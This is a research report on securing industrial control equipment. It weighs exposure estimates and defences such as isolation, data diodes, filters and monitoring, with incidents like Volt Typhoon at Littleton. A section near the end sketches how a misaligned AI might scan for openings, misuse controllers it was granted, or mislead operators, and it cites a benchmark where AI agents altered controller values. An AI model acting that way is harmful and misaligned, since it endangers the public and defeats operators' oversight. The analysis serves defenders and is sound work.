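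Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program goes further by sending engineers to work with the organisations that protect OT. Its partners include Rockwell Automation, which could use the help to patch its own products. When it announced the programme in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It also wrote that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). The programme is starting with a small group to learn which methods are practical.

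Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, have made the offer that comes closest to dealing with installation. They are putting $10 million into a foundation that will help up to 500 utilities, which averages $20,000 each if it reaches all 500. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reports that Dragos will provide tools that identify the devices on a network and suggest ways to deal with their flaws. Accenture will set up the tools and support the staff who use them, and SANS will train employees.

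Utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue can apply, which the companies say covers 97% of American utilities, so the help would reach only a small fraction of those eligible, at least at first. It includes installing security tools but not updating or replacing controllers. A town with an unsupported controller on its only pump would still have to find the money for a new one and a way to supply water while replacing it.

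These programmes could still prevent attacks without installing any patches. A technician who finds a controller open to the internet and disconnects it can do more for a small utility than an AI that discovers another flaw in the controller's firmware. The Texas pilot should end around March 2027. The number of controllers that utilities have disconnected, updated or replaced by then would be a better measure of its success than the number of flaws found.

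## How much critical infrastructure stays exploitable?

Nobody has counted the control equipment in use, so exactly how much of it attackers could exploit is unknown. Umbelino (2026) notes in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* that large organisations never quite finish listing their own systems and that national totals rarely exist. Security companies can count the devices on their customers' networks, and researchers can count those that respond to an internet scan. Some published figures are shares of devices, while others are shares of flaws, security notices or organisations, so they cannot simply be added or multiplied.

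### Devices with known flaws

Microsoft published the most direct estimate in 2023, using data from its customers' networks. Microsoft's *Critical Cybersecurity Challenges* divides devices in industrial control networks into four groups:

| Condition | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Known flaw that cannot be patched | 46% |
| Known flaw that could be patched | 32% |
| No known flaw | 15% |
| Patched by the owner | 7% |

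Microsoft probably meant 46% of all devices, because the four groups add up to 100% only if it did. However, another Microsoft page describes the 46% as a share of the vulnerable devices, which would make it about 36% of all devices.

In 2023, owners had patched only 7 of every 39 devices that could be patched, or about 18%. Even so, devices that could not be patched outnumbered those that owners had left unpatched. The figures are now three years old, and companies that pay for monitoring may maintain their equipment better than others do. Microsoft also sells security products, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

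In 2025 Claroty used a narrower measure and reported that 12% of almost one million OT devices had a flaw that attackers are known to have exploited somewhere. The devices belonged to 270 organisations, including Claroty's customers. Microsoft's figure of 78% is higher mostly because the definitions differ, since attackers have used only a small fraction of known flaws. More than 96,000 of the 111,000 affected devices were in manufacturing, so the result is weak evidence about waterworks or power stations.

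Neither company's figure captures equipment that is insecure by design, which may have no listed flaw at all and could sit in Microsoft's 15%.

### Notices without a patch

When someone discloses a flaw, the manufacturer or a government agency usually publishes a notice called an advisory. Dragos (2026) found that 26% of the advisories it reviewed for 2025 offered neither a patch nor any other way to reduce the risk, though its summary of the same annual review, *Launched* (2026), gives 25%. Dragos, which sells advice on handling such cases, says it had to supply alternative protections for 52% of advisories.

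EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) covers advisories from 2024 and 2025. In 7.5% of them, the product had reached end of life and would get no fix. The 45% that recommended upgrading the hardware may matter more, because an AI that writes patches would not help an owner whose only official remedy is to buy a new device. EmberOT sells network sensors, which it recommends for equipment that nobody can patch.

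A quarter of advisories does not mean a quarter of devices, because one advisory may cover a controller with a million units in service and another a product that few people bought. A manufacturer may also release a patch after the first notice. Manufacturers that search hard for flaws publish more advisories. Siemens had 282 in EmberOT's data, while a manufacturer with none may not have looked. Counts based on CISA's advisories also miss most industrial flaws, since only 22% of those published in 2025 had a CISA advisory, according to Forescout.

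Most of these flaws have never been used in a known attack. Of the 2,203 that EmberOT counted as high or critical severity, 29 were on CISA's list of exploited flaws. Dragos judged that only 2% or 3% of flaws needed immediate action. These figures help an owner decide what to patch this month, but they are weaker evidence about which flaws a misaligned AI could exploit. Human attackers have had little reason to write exploits for the other 2,174, because their time is limited and they can often get in with a default password, but with AI, writing an exploit takes less work.

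### Control devices on the internet

In 2025, the security company Bitsight found about 180,000 internet addresses a month that responded over one of 15 industrial protocols. For the 13 protocols it had also tracked in 2024, the count peaked in January 2025 and then stayed near 170,000. Exposure of the same kinds of device through other services, such as built-in web servers, was slowly rising.

*All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) found around 150,000 addresses in 175 countries, across 17 protocols. *Global ICS Exposures* (Hannenberg, 2025) reports more than 145,000 exposed services, over a third of them in the United States. Both totals rest on scans by the same company, Censys, so they don't independently confirm each other.

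Some of these devices are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. Mladenov and colleagues estimated that honeypots made up 15% of the addresses in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. The share was as high as 92% for some protocols. The team was fairly sure of about two-thirds of these identifications. Bitsight removes known honeypots from its counts but expects to miss some.

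Definitions can change the total far more than decoys do. Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory counted 19.6 million exposed OT devices and services in 2024, on 1.77 million addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet*. That is more than ten times as many addresses as the academic study found. The report's examples of exposure include remote access portals, building automation servers and other industrial services.

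Far fewer exposed devices run something important. Censys' *Research Report* found more than 40,000 exposed control devices in the United States, but over half used protocols for building systems such as heating and lighting. About 18,000, or 45%, were more likely to control industrial systems. If the same share applied worldwide and a quarter of the academic study's 150,000 addresses were decoys, about 50,000 exposed industrial devices would remain. Nobody has checked whether the American share holds elsewhere.

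Researchers usually cannot tell what those 50,000 devices do, because many of the addresses belong to mobile or satellite internet providers and the scan does not show which customer is using one. Umbelino points out that this also makes it hard to warn the owner. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) tracked more than 10,000 exposed devices over four years and found that they stayed connected and unpatched, but the fall in exposed Rockwell controllers since 2020 suggests that owners do sometimes act.

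### How unsupported equipment builds up

Simple arithmetic gives another estimate. Suppose that a type of controller lasts L years, that its maker supports each unit for S years after installation, and that owners have installed the same number every year. The ages of the controllers in service are then spread evenly between zero and L. Any unit older than S is unsupported, so:

unsupported share = (L − S) / L = 1 − S/L

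With a service life of 25 years and a support period of 10, the unsupported share is 1 − 10/25, or 60%. Other values give very different answers:

| Service life (L) | 5 years of support | 10 years of support | 15 years of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 20 years | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 25 years | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 30 years | 83% | 67% | 50% |

The service lives have some backing in published sources. Umbelino gives 20 to 30 years for industrial hardware, and NIST gives a more cautious 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. The support periods are assumptions, because manufacturers' policies vary and nobody has published an industry average.

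The ages of real equipment aren't evenly spread. A country that installed most of its waterworks controls 20 years ago would have more unsupported equipment than the formula predicts, and one that has just built hundreds of solar farms would have less. Manufacturers also tend to end support for a whole model at once, so a unit bought late in the model's life gets fewer years of updates.

In the same model, better products would help slowly. If every new controller from today were secure for its whole life, and owners replaced the oldest 1/L of their equipment each year, 1 − t/L of today's controllers would still be in service after t years. With a 25-year life, that is 60% after ten years, 20% after twenty and none after twenty-five.

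The unsupported share would not fall in the first ten years. Each year owners would scrap the oldest 4% of the stock, but another 4% would turn ten years old and lose support. The share would start to fall only after the last of today's controllers had lost support. This assumes that owners always replace the oldest equipment first. If they replaced 4% at random each year, 66% of today's controllers would remain after ten years and 36% after twenty-five.

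An unsupported controller may have no serious flaw, and a supported one may still obey commands from anyone, so the 60% in the main example is an estimate of how much equipment has lost its normal source of repairs, not of how much is exploitable. It is fairly close to Microsoft's 46%, but that does not confirm either number.

### From exploitable to consequential

To estimate how many exploitable devices are also reachable and consequential, start with an imaginary million industrial devices. Published figures can fill in some of the steps:

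| Step | Share applied | Where the share comes from | Devices left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All devices | – | Assumed round number | 1,000,000 |
| Exploitable: known flaw that cannot be patched | 46% | Published by Microsoft, 2023 | 460,000 |
| Reachable: insecure internet connection | 3.7% | Published by Claroty | about 17,000 |
| Consequential: serious harm if compromised | 10% | Assumed | about 1,700 |

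The estimate of about 1,700 devices in a million is uncertain mainly because no published study measures what share of controllers could cause serious harm. The estimate assumes 10%. If the share were 1%, about 170 devices would remain.

The 3.7% is uncertain too. It comes from a sample of more than 125,000 OT assets. According to 24x7, Claroty counted a connection as insecure if the device communicated with the internet generally, excluding one-way traffic and contact with its manufacturer or security software. Some of those devices may not respond to connections from unknown sources. But an intruder who is already inside a company's network can reach devices that have no internet connection. Dragos (2026) places 73% of flaws deep within control networks and 22% near the border with the office network, so most flaws are useful mainly to someone who has already broken in. Dragos also found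 weak separation between IT and OT in 81% of its assessments. If an intruder could reach half of the 460,000 exploitable devices, and 10% of those were consequential, there would be 23,000 consequential devices within reach.

### Why multiplying the shares can mislead

The table assumes that unpatchable devices are as likely to be online as other devices. If they are more likely or less likely, the answer changes.

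Suppose that out of 1,000 controllers, 600 are exploitable, 100 are reachable and 100 are consequential. Multiplying 60% by 10% by 10% gives six controllers with all three properties. But the true number could be 100, if the reachable controllers are also the consequential ones and all of them are exploitable. It could also be zero, if the owners put only their newest or least important equipment online.

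Claroty's data suggests that exploitable devices are online more often than chance would predict. 12% of devices had an exploited flaw and 3.7% had an insecure connection, so about 0.4% would have both if the two were unrelated. BetaNews' *Traditional vulnerability management overlooks risky systems* reports that, in an analysis of more than 20 million devices, 1.6% of OT and medical devices had both and were also "high risk". That is nearly four times the expected share, even though it counts only "high risk" devices.

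The comparison is rough because the three figures come from different samples, and only the largest includes medical devices. "High risk" also overlaps with the other conditions. Claroty's *38% of Riskiest Cyber-Physical Systems Overlooked by Traditional Vulnerability Management Approaches* (2024) lists known flaws, weak passwords and the consequences of failure among the factors that make a device high risk.

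The type of device may explain part of the pattern. Staff use engineering workstations and operator screens to change a plant's settings. Of these machines, 13% had an insecure connection, and 36% of those also had an exploited flaw, so 4.7% of all workstations and operator screens had both.

Systems that are easier to reach may be ones where an attack would do less damage. An attack on a large power station would do more harm than one on a village waterworks, but the power station also has more money to spend on security. New controllers can also be more exposed than old ones, since they often come with web servers and cloud connections. A measured overlap, like the 1.6%, is therefore more useful than multiplying separate shares, which assumes they are independent.

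### Many identical devices

A count of vulnerable devices also leaves out whether they would fail together. Suppose 100 waterworks each have a 1% chance per year of losing their controls, for unrelated reasons. On average, one fails each year, and the chance of ten or more failing in a given year is less than one in ten million.

Now suppose all 100 waterworks have the same controller with the same password, and there is a 1% chance per year that someone attacks them all. The average is still one failure a year, but the failures come 100 at a time. Neighbouring towns could normally lend staff to a waterworks in trouble, but not if they were all running their own pumps by hand. The supplier might also have only a few spare controllers.

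Real equipment has this kind of uniformity. For example, contractors had set up similar networks for victims of the July 2026 water attacks. Uniformity can also cross brands. CODESYS software runs controllers from more than 500 hardware makers, according to Umbelino, so one flaw in it can affect many of them. The Unitronics attacks that began in 2023 compromised at least 75 devices, including at least 34 in the American water sector, according to CISA figures that Dragos quotes.

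If an attacker can reuse one method, 1,700 vulnerable devices of the same model could be more serious than 23,000 devices that each require separate work.

### Who can pay and who has to

Large American electricity companies must meet security standards, and their regulators generally let them recover the cost through customers' bills. Small waterworks do not have the same obligation or income. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, but does not require them to replace insecure controllers. A town council that wants to replace one has to raise water charges or find a grant.

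There is some evidence that regulation helps. In a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, regulated sites had about 50% fewer financial losses and safety impacts from incidents, according to Dragos (2025). Regulated sites are probably also larger and richer, so regulation may not explain the whole difference.

Neither money nor regulation removes old equipment entirely. Almost all the industrial protocols that Bitsight tracks have secure versions, but few owners use them. Most North American utilities that use DNP3, which is common in both electricity and water, run it without authentication. Banks have large budgets and strict regulators, yet Business Wire reports a legacy Windows share of 29% in financial services, compared with 35% in healthcare and 39% in retail. Those figures concern ordinary computers, but they suggest that a well-funded sector may be only moderately better than a poorly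 funded one.

The electricity sector also has small owners. The American standards mostly apply to large power stations and high-voltage lines, so a wind or solar farm may be too small to fall under the strictest rules. Dragos calls the December 2025 attack in Poland the first major coordinated attack on such sites. Losing one wind farm hardly affects a national grid, but losing hundreds that use the same remote-control equipment might disrupt it.

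Factory owners can often afford better security and have a strong incentive to buy it, because a stoppage costs them money directly. Owners of offices and other buildings have less incentive. Claroty examined nearly half a million building management systems in more than 500 organisations and found that 75% of the organisations had at least one system with an exploited flaw. An attack on most of these systems would cause discomfort, but hospitals and data centres can't go without cooling for long.

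The equipment that stays exploitable longest will probably belong to small water systems, small power producers and poorer hospitals. Each serves relatively few people, which limits the harm from one failure. But there are many of them, and they often rely on the same contractors and products.

### If defensive AI worked perfectly

Suppose AI found every flaw, wrote a correct patch wherever one was possible, and helped owners install it at the next outage. In Microsoft's data, this would fix the 32% of devices that had an available patch but not the 46% that had none.

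The 46% could be too high. Some of those devices may lack a patch only because the maker didn't think one was worth writing. A perfect AI could write those patches cheaply, though some devices would not accept them. The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out devices that are insecure by design but have no listed flaw.

A reasonable estimate is that a third to two-thirds of today's industrial devices would stay exploitable until their owners replaced them. Assuming ten years of support, the formula gives a third for a service life of 15 years and two-thirds for 30 years, and Microsoft's figure falls within that range. The estimate is a judgement based on weak data. If AI becomes good at patching products whose makers have abandoned them, the share could fall below a third.

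The evidence doesn't support a similar range for devices that an attacker can also reach and whose failure would have serious consequences. Changing two uncertain inputs in the worked example raised the estimate from 170 devices per million to 23,000. That gap depends mainly on how far an intruder can get through the owner's network and what happens when a particular machine fails, so better patches would not narrow it.

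## Does isolating old equipment work?

Isolation is the main protection for equipment that nobody can patch. It leaves the equipment's flaws in place but limits who can reach them. At a waterworks, the mildest form is to take a pump controller off the public internet, and the strictest is to cut every link between the plant and the outside world. Stricter forms stop more attackers but also make the plant harder to run.

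| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost in daily work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the public internet | Strangers who scan for exposed devices | Intruders already in the owner's network | Staff can't check equipment directly from home | Good |
| Controlled remote access | Direct connections to the device | Misuse by approved users, flaws in the gateway | Extra logins, and contractors have to request access | Fair |
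| Segmentation | Spread from one part of the network to another | Attacks along permitted connections | Someone has to keep track of every connection the plant needs | Fair |
| Filters ("virtual patching") | Known attacks and forbidden commands | New attacks, harmful use of permitted commands | Rules need testing and updating | Weak |
| One-way gateway | Commands from outside | Other connections, infected laptops | No remote control or repair | Fair |
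| Full physical separation | Network attacks from outside | USB drives, laptops, insiders | Staff carry data and updates by hand | Fair |

The grades are rough judgements. They rest on internet scans and accounts of real attacks, not on controlled trials.

### Getting equipment off the internet

Disconnecting controllers would have closed the route used in the July 2026 water attacks, but owners may not disconnect equipment when warned.

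The most encouraging result also comes from American waterworks. In October 2024, Censys found nearly 400 operator screens for water facilities online, all running the same software. Anyone with a browser could view 264 of them and control another 40. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* describes how the company alerted both the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the software's maker, which was polite but made no commitments. The EPA enlisted its regional offices and contacted the maker, which then began helping its customers.

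Within nine days, 24% of the open screens were secure, and by mid-November 58% were. In May 2025 fewer than 20 were still open, a fall of more than 93%. Censys checked this with its own scans and accounted for devices that had changed address.

There was no comparison group, so some utilities may have acted for other reasons, such as the general warning about exposed water screens that CISA (2024) and the EPA published that December. The same company also made all the screens and could contact its customers. Officials would find it harder to reach the owners of thousands of unrelated controllers.

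A larger test involves fuel gauges, small computers that measure fuel and detect leaks at petrol stations, hospitals and power plants. In April 2026 an American fuel industry group warned its members about attacks on the gauges, and US agencies helped coordinate the response. Umbelino reports in *Thousands of Exposed Fuel Gauges Just Left the Internet* that between 4,300 and 5,300 American addresses had responded to scans each month since June 2025. By June 2026 only 2,354 did, 56% below the March peak. The count in other countries fell by about 26%.

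Umbelino also had a rough comparison group. Most of the American gauges used one common connection setting, and their number fell by 65% between January and June. Gauges with a less common setting fell by only 4%, from 885 to 849. The same scanner counted both groups, so a scanning fault is unlikely to explain the larger drop. Umbelino estimates that about three-quarters of the missing addresses were real removals and that the rest had probably changed.

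The fall therefore seems real, but its cause is less clear. Owners heard about the attacks and the advice at the same time, so either could have prompted them to act. An internet provider that blocked the common setting for all its customers would also have produced this pattern. Whatever caused the fall barely affected the 849 gauges with the other setting.

Warnings sent as a single email do much worse. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) compared organisations that were emailed a report on their security faults with others that were not. After eight months, the recipients had fixed 52% of their serious faults and the others 54%. The study compared only 79 faults, so it could have missed a modest effect. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020) found contact details for 50 industrial systems that gave strangers access to data or controls. Four months after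 the researchers began contacting the owners, 47 of the systems were still online.

Warnings may work better when they come from someone with authority. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024), a study of faulty internet name servers, not industrial equipment, found that repairs sped up after researchers wrote to 168 national response teams. In the water case, the EPA and the manufacturer could help each utility and check on its progress.

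Official warnings can fail to get exposed equipment taken offline. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* counted 3,891 exposed Rockwell controllers in the United States in April 2026, when US agencies warned that attackers were disrupting them. On 30 July, Censys' *CISA Alert* counted 2,945, about 24% fewer. Most of the controllers had stayed online for nearly four months after the warning, and a new wave of attacks was already under way. The attackers may have disconnected some of the controllers missing from the second count.

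Owners often act only after an attack in their own country. Forescout's *Better Safe Than Sorry* reports that the number of exposed Unitronics controllers fell by almost 48%, from more than 1,800 to 937, in about two months after the attacks of November 2023. The decline in Israel had begun in early 2022, when attackers first hit the devices there, but American owners did not act until attacks reached the United States.

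It isn't clear that the improvement lasted. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* counted 1,697 exposed Unitronics controllers in June 2025 and 1,649 in March 2026. Some controllers may have come back online, or Censys may detect more of them than Forescout did.

### Controlled remote access

A small waterworks may have no engineer of its own, so a contractor has to reach the pump controller remotely. CISA advises owners to route this access through a gateway or a virtual private network, an encrypted connection that only approved users can open.

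*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in 2026 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with agencies from six other countries, describes a stricter arrangement. The contractor logs in to a gateway in a buffer zone between the office and control networks. The gateway checks the contractor's identity and relays the session to the controller, so the controller is never directly exposed to the internet. The owner opens the connection only for the length of the job. For obsolete equipment, the NCSC suggests owners may want to allow changes only from a computer on site.

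This arrangement makes the gateway a target. The attackers in Poland and those who disabled Viasat's modems got in through poorly secured remote-access devices. The NCSC therefore wants owners to update gateways routinely, replace them before support ends, and require a strong second form of identification. An owner who keeps a controller for 25 years may have to buy several gateways to protect it.

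A gateway also gives little protection if there is another way into the plant's network. Forescout found that contractors often deliver packaged equipment that puts devices online without the owner knowing. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* that contractors may have connected most of the exposed US water controllers this way.

Even nuclear plants have had forgotten network connections. In January 2003, the Slammer worm entered the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's link that bypassed the firewall. Staff had believed that the firewall protected the network. The worm disabled a safety display for nearly five hours but caused no danger because the reactor was already shut down.

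### Segmentation

In a flat network, any device can contact any other. The NCSC gives the example of a contractor who connects to service one machine and can then reach every machine in the plant. Segmentation allows only the connections that the plant needs. The most fine-grained segmentation lets a sensor communicate only with its own controller.

NotPetya showed how much damage a flat network allows. In June 2017 attackers hid this destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread by itself through the networks of companies that used the software. It exploited a Windows flaw but also used stolen passwords, so it could infect patched computers too. At the shipping company Maersk, it disabled computers around the world and halted port terminals far from Ukraine.

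The intruders who crossed from a Polish wind farm to a heating plant in December 2025 exploited the same weakness. A rule that let each site contact only the electricity distributor would have closed that route. Both cases are good evidence that missing barriers make attacks worse, but neither measures how often a barrier stops a skilled intruder.

Segmenting a network is cheap compared with replacing its controllers, but it takes continual work. Staff have to find out which machines depend on each other, and a mistake can stop the industrial process. Each new sensor or contractor brings a request for another exception to the segmentation rules, and with enough exceptions, almost any machine can reach any other again.

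The NCSC regards segmentation around obsolete products as a temporary measure and wants owners to set a date for replacing them. It also advises against using an obsolete device to enforce security, because an intruder may be able to take over that device.

### Filters in front of a flawed device

A filter can read each message on its way to a controller and reject the dangerous ones. When it blocks attacks on a known flaw, vendors often call it a virtual patch, although it changes nothing in the device. Schneier and Raghavan recommend such filters among other restrictive layers for unpatchable equipment.

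The owner can write the rules to block messages that look like a known attack. This works for a coding error that only a malformed message can trigger, but it fails for a controller that is insecure by design, because the attacker's messages look the same as an engineer's. The owner can instead allow only expected messages, which the NCSC prefers.

For the town's pump controller, the filter might let the operator's screen read the tank level and set a starting level between two and four metres. It would block new programs and changes to the controller's address. An intruder who took over the screen could still set an inconvenient level, but could not lock out the operators or remove an alarm from the program.

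The filter has to parse the controller's protocol in detail, and staff have to relax the filter's rules whenever an engineer needs to change the controller's program. The filter can inspect encrypted messages only by decrypting them, so an intruder who takes it over may be able to read or alter everything that passes through.

Little public evidence exists on how well filters work in real plants. The NCSC explains what filters can do but gives no success rates. PLCBench offers indirect support for them, because the AI agents in that test achieved their goals by changing stored numbers in the controllers. PLCBench did not test a filter, but one that allowed only readings would have blocked those changes unless the agents could get around it.

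Udinmwen's figure suggests that many owners have no patch to install, so better evidence would be valuable. Until it exists, a filter is a reasonable addition to other barriers but a poor substitute for them.

### One-way gateways

A data diode is a gateway whose hardware can send data in only one direction, whatever its settings. It typically has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, with no path back. If a diode connects a plant's control equipment to its office network, office staff can see the level in a tank but can't send commands to a pump. A firewall can enforce a similar rule in software, but a mistake in its settings or a flaw in its code can reopen the return path.

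A data diode that only lets data out prevents remote control and remote repair through that link. Much ordinary software also needs a reply to each message, so the plant has to keep a copy of its records outside the control network for office programs to query. Owners who want two-way communication may install a second diode pointing inwards. The NCSC warns against joining two diodes with software that handles untrusted data on the protected side, since a flaw in that software could let an attack through.

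American nuclear plants use one-way gateways or full separation to protect their most important control and safety systems from their office networks. No attacker is publicly known to have sent commands back through one of these gateways to disrupt a reactor. The plants also have armed guards, strict rules on portable devices and separate safety systems, so the gateways are not the only reason for this record. But the plants do show that a complex facility can run for years without letting its office network send commands to critical equipment.

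The NCSC notes that if an owner has to cut a plant's other connections in an emergency, the diode's one-way link may be able to stay up, so staff elsewhere can still see what the plant is doing.

### Full physical separation

An air-gapped network has no connection to any other network. People still have to move data across the gap, usually on USB drives or laptops, and attackers have learned to use these devices.

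The security software company ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 publicly known sets of malware built to attack air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to carry data in or out, and all were designed for some form of espionage. A later ESET investigation found that a group called GoldenJackal had stolen information from air-gapped European government systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*.

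Seventeen is a small number for 15 years of effort by well-funded attackers, which suggests that air gaps stop most of them. But it is a minimum, because spies try to avoid discovery. Sabotage may be easier than espionage in one respect, since a saboteur doesn't need to get data back out. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that was not connected to the internet.

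All 17 cases involved USB drives, so controlling them is an obvious precaution. ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports where possible, cleaning drives before use and preventing programs from running directly from them. These rules inconvenience engineers, who need portable media to install patches. An air gap can therefore leave equipment unpatched for longer, which makes the owner rely even more on the gap.

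### If the attacker is an AI

Taking a controller off the internet doesn't protect it from an AI already in the office network. The best models did well enough against Zero Energy, a simulated company network, that an owner should assume an AI may reach the boundary between the office network and the control equipment. Software barriers at that boundary may have flaws that an AI can find, so they need constant patching. A data diode doesn't depend on flawless code to block commands, which makes it more attractive as AI improves.

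Patience would help an attacker because isolation has to hold for the whole life of the equipment. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that somebody accidentally opens a route to a controller, perhaps by installing a modem. The chance of at least one opening in 15 years is 1 − 0.99^180, or about 84%. If the monthly risk is halved, the chance is still about 59%. An attacker would also have to notice the opening before the owner closed it, but an AI could check thousands of sites continuously with little effort. Regular searches for new connections are therefore as important as the original barrier.

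Isolation is weakest against an AI that the operator has given access to the equipment. A utility might let an AI agent send commands to its controllers to predict faults or adjust pumps. Firewalls and filters would let those commands through because the utility had approved them. If the agent were misaligned, it could misuse the controllers without exploiting a security flaw.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, recommends sending data out to the AI instead of giving the AI lasting access to the control network. It also recommends that people approve important actions and that the plant be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in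 operational technology.

The guidance is mainly about unreliable AI and outside attackers, but most of it would also restrain a misaligned AI. An AI that receives readings through a one-way data diode cannot stop a pump by itself. But the advice is voluntary, and commercial pressure may work against it. CISA notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and it advises buyers to ask whether the product works offline and whether they can switch the AI off.

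An AI can also affect equipment through the people who work on it, however well it is isolated. An AI with no connection to the plant could advise an operator to raise a tank level or ignore an alarm. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors, and warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. An engineer might also ask an AI to write a control program, copy it to a USB drive and load it into an air-gapped controller. The air gap would not block a harmful program, so the plant's safety would depend on whether the engineer had understood and tested it.

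## Can monitoring and manual operation contain an attack?

When isolation fails, the owner has to notice the intruder and keep the plant running without the computers the intruder has reached. Monitoring and manual operation suit unpatchable equipment because neither requires changing the device. Monitoring has helped expose real intrusions, but often months after they began. Manual operation has restored power and kept factories going, but few owners are sure they could keep it up for more than two days.

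### Watching the network and the process

A passive monitor receives a copy of the traffic on a control network and sends nothing to the controllers, so it can't disturb them. It lists the devices it detects, records which ones normally communicate, and raises an alarm when something changes. For example, it might detect an unfamiliar laptop sending a new program to the town's pump controller.

Active scanning sends messages to each device to identify it. Office security teams do this routinely, but an old controller may freeze or restart when it gets a message its designers didn't expect. In 2005 Sandia National Laboratories described a simple scan that made an idle robotic arm swing through 180 degrees. Another scan halted the control system of a chip factory and ruined about $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Dragos' *xOT-Native Network Visibility and Security Monitoring* (2026) argues that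 office security tools cannot operate safely on control networks. Dragos sells the alternative, but passive monitoring, which only listens to existing traffic, is still the safer way to start.

A passive monitor detects only traffic that passes its sensor. If a contractor has plugged a cellular modem into a controller, an attacker's messages may reach it without ever crossing the monitored network. This is a serious gap because most of the exposed Rockwell controllers in the United States were on mobile networks.

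Monitoring the physical process means checking whether the readings are consistent with each other. For example, if the pump is running and nobody is using much water, the tank should be filling. This can catch attacks that look normal on the network, such as a harmful command sent from the operator's own screen. The check fails if the attacker falsifies the readings, as the Iranian-affiliated group did in American plants, unless staff can compare them with a gauge outside the control system.

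### How many owners are watching?

Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. But Dragos found adequate monitoring in 46% of its own assessments, and 49% of respondents to a 2025 SANS Institute survey said they had detection designed for OT. Organisations that hire Dragos or answer security surveys are probably more careful than average, which would explain much of the difference. Dragos also sells monitoring, so it benefits from a low estimate.

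Owners who do monitor often miss some devices. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 68% of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every connected device.

The latest SANS survey covered 696 practitioners. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from about half the year before. The share of organisations with an incident rose from 22% to 34%, according to *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026). Some of this change may come from the difference in samples, since the previous survey, reported in *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (SANS Institute, 2025), covered only about 330 people.

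Dedicated OT monitoring detected 38% of the incidents in the 2026 survey, more than any other method. That suggests monitoring is useful, but it doesn't show how much sooner owners with monitoring find intruders than owners without it. Surveys also leave out undetected intrusions.

Recorded network traffic can help a utility tell whether an attack caused a malfunction. Of the incidents that Dragos investigated in 2025, 30% began with operational trouble that the owner couldn't explain. In most of those cases, nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. Without such records, a utility may spend days repairing a pump while an intruder is still in its network.

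### Volt Typhoon in Littleton

Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments serves two Massachusetts towns with about 15,000 people. In November 2023, an FBI agent phoned its manager, Nick Lawler, to say that hackers had broken into the utility's network. Lawler thought the call was a scam. The hackers were from the China-linked group Volt Typhoon, and Littleton was one of about 200 victims on the FBI's list.

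The hackers had been inside since February, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*, and had collected data on the utility's OT systems. Lawler told The Register's Lyons that they got in through a firewall flaw. The flaw could have been patched, since the firewall's maker had released a fix in December 2022, but Littleton's contractor had still not installed it the following August.

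Dragos had installed sensors at Littleton before the FBI called. Lyons dates the installation to August and credits the sensors with spotting unusual traffic to China. But the American Public Power Association, which helped arrange the sensors, says the FBI raised the alarm and the sensors then confirmed how far the intruders had gone. In its case study, Dragos also describes a hurried deployment after the compromise was discovered. That version seems more likely, because Dragos has no reason to understate its own part. If so, monitoring helped Littleton trace and remove the intruders but did not find them first.

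Volt Typhoon is hard to detect because it mostly uses software already on its victims' computers. Dragos' penetration testers used the same approach, and 56% of their tests succeeded without setting off an alert.

CBS News reports that the intruders were caught before they had operational control. It is unclear what stopped them from going further. MITRE's *Dark Reading* summary credits segmentation, but Lawler described a flat network that anyone with an administrator's password could cross. Federal officials asked Littleton to leave the flaw open for about another month so they could watch the intruders. The intruders were gone a week before Christmas, and the utility then rebuilt its network from scratch with free help from CISA.

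### Testing a detector

Many researchers test attack detectors on recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a six-stage test plant in Singapore, because they can't attack a town's water supply. The recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, according to *PhaseNet++* (2026). A detector typically learns from the normal days, then scores how unusual each later moment looks and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

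A detector that usually scores attacks higher than normal operation can still be useless if its threshold is badly chosen. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) examined two detectors that, given a random attack moment and a random normal moment from SWaT, would score the attack higher more than 80% of the time. But with thresholds based on their training data, they flagged about 80% of normal moments.

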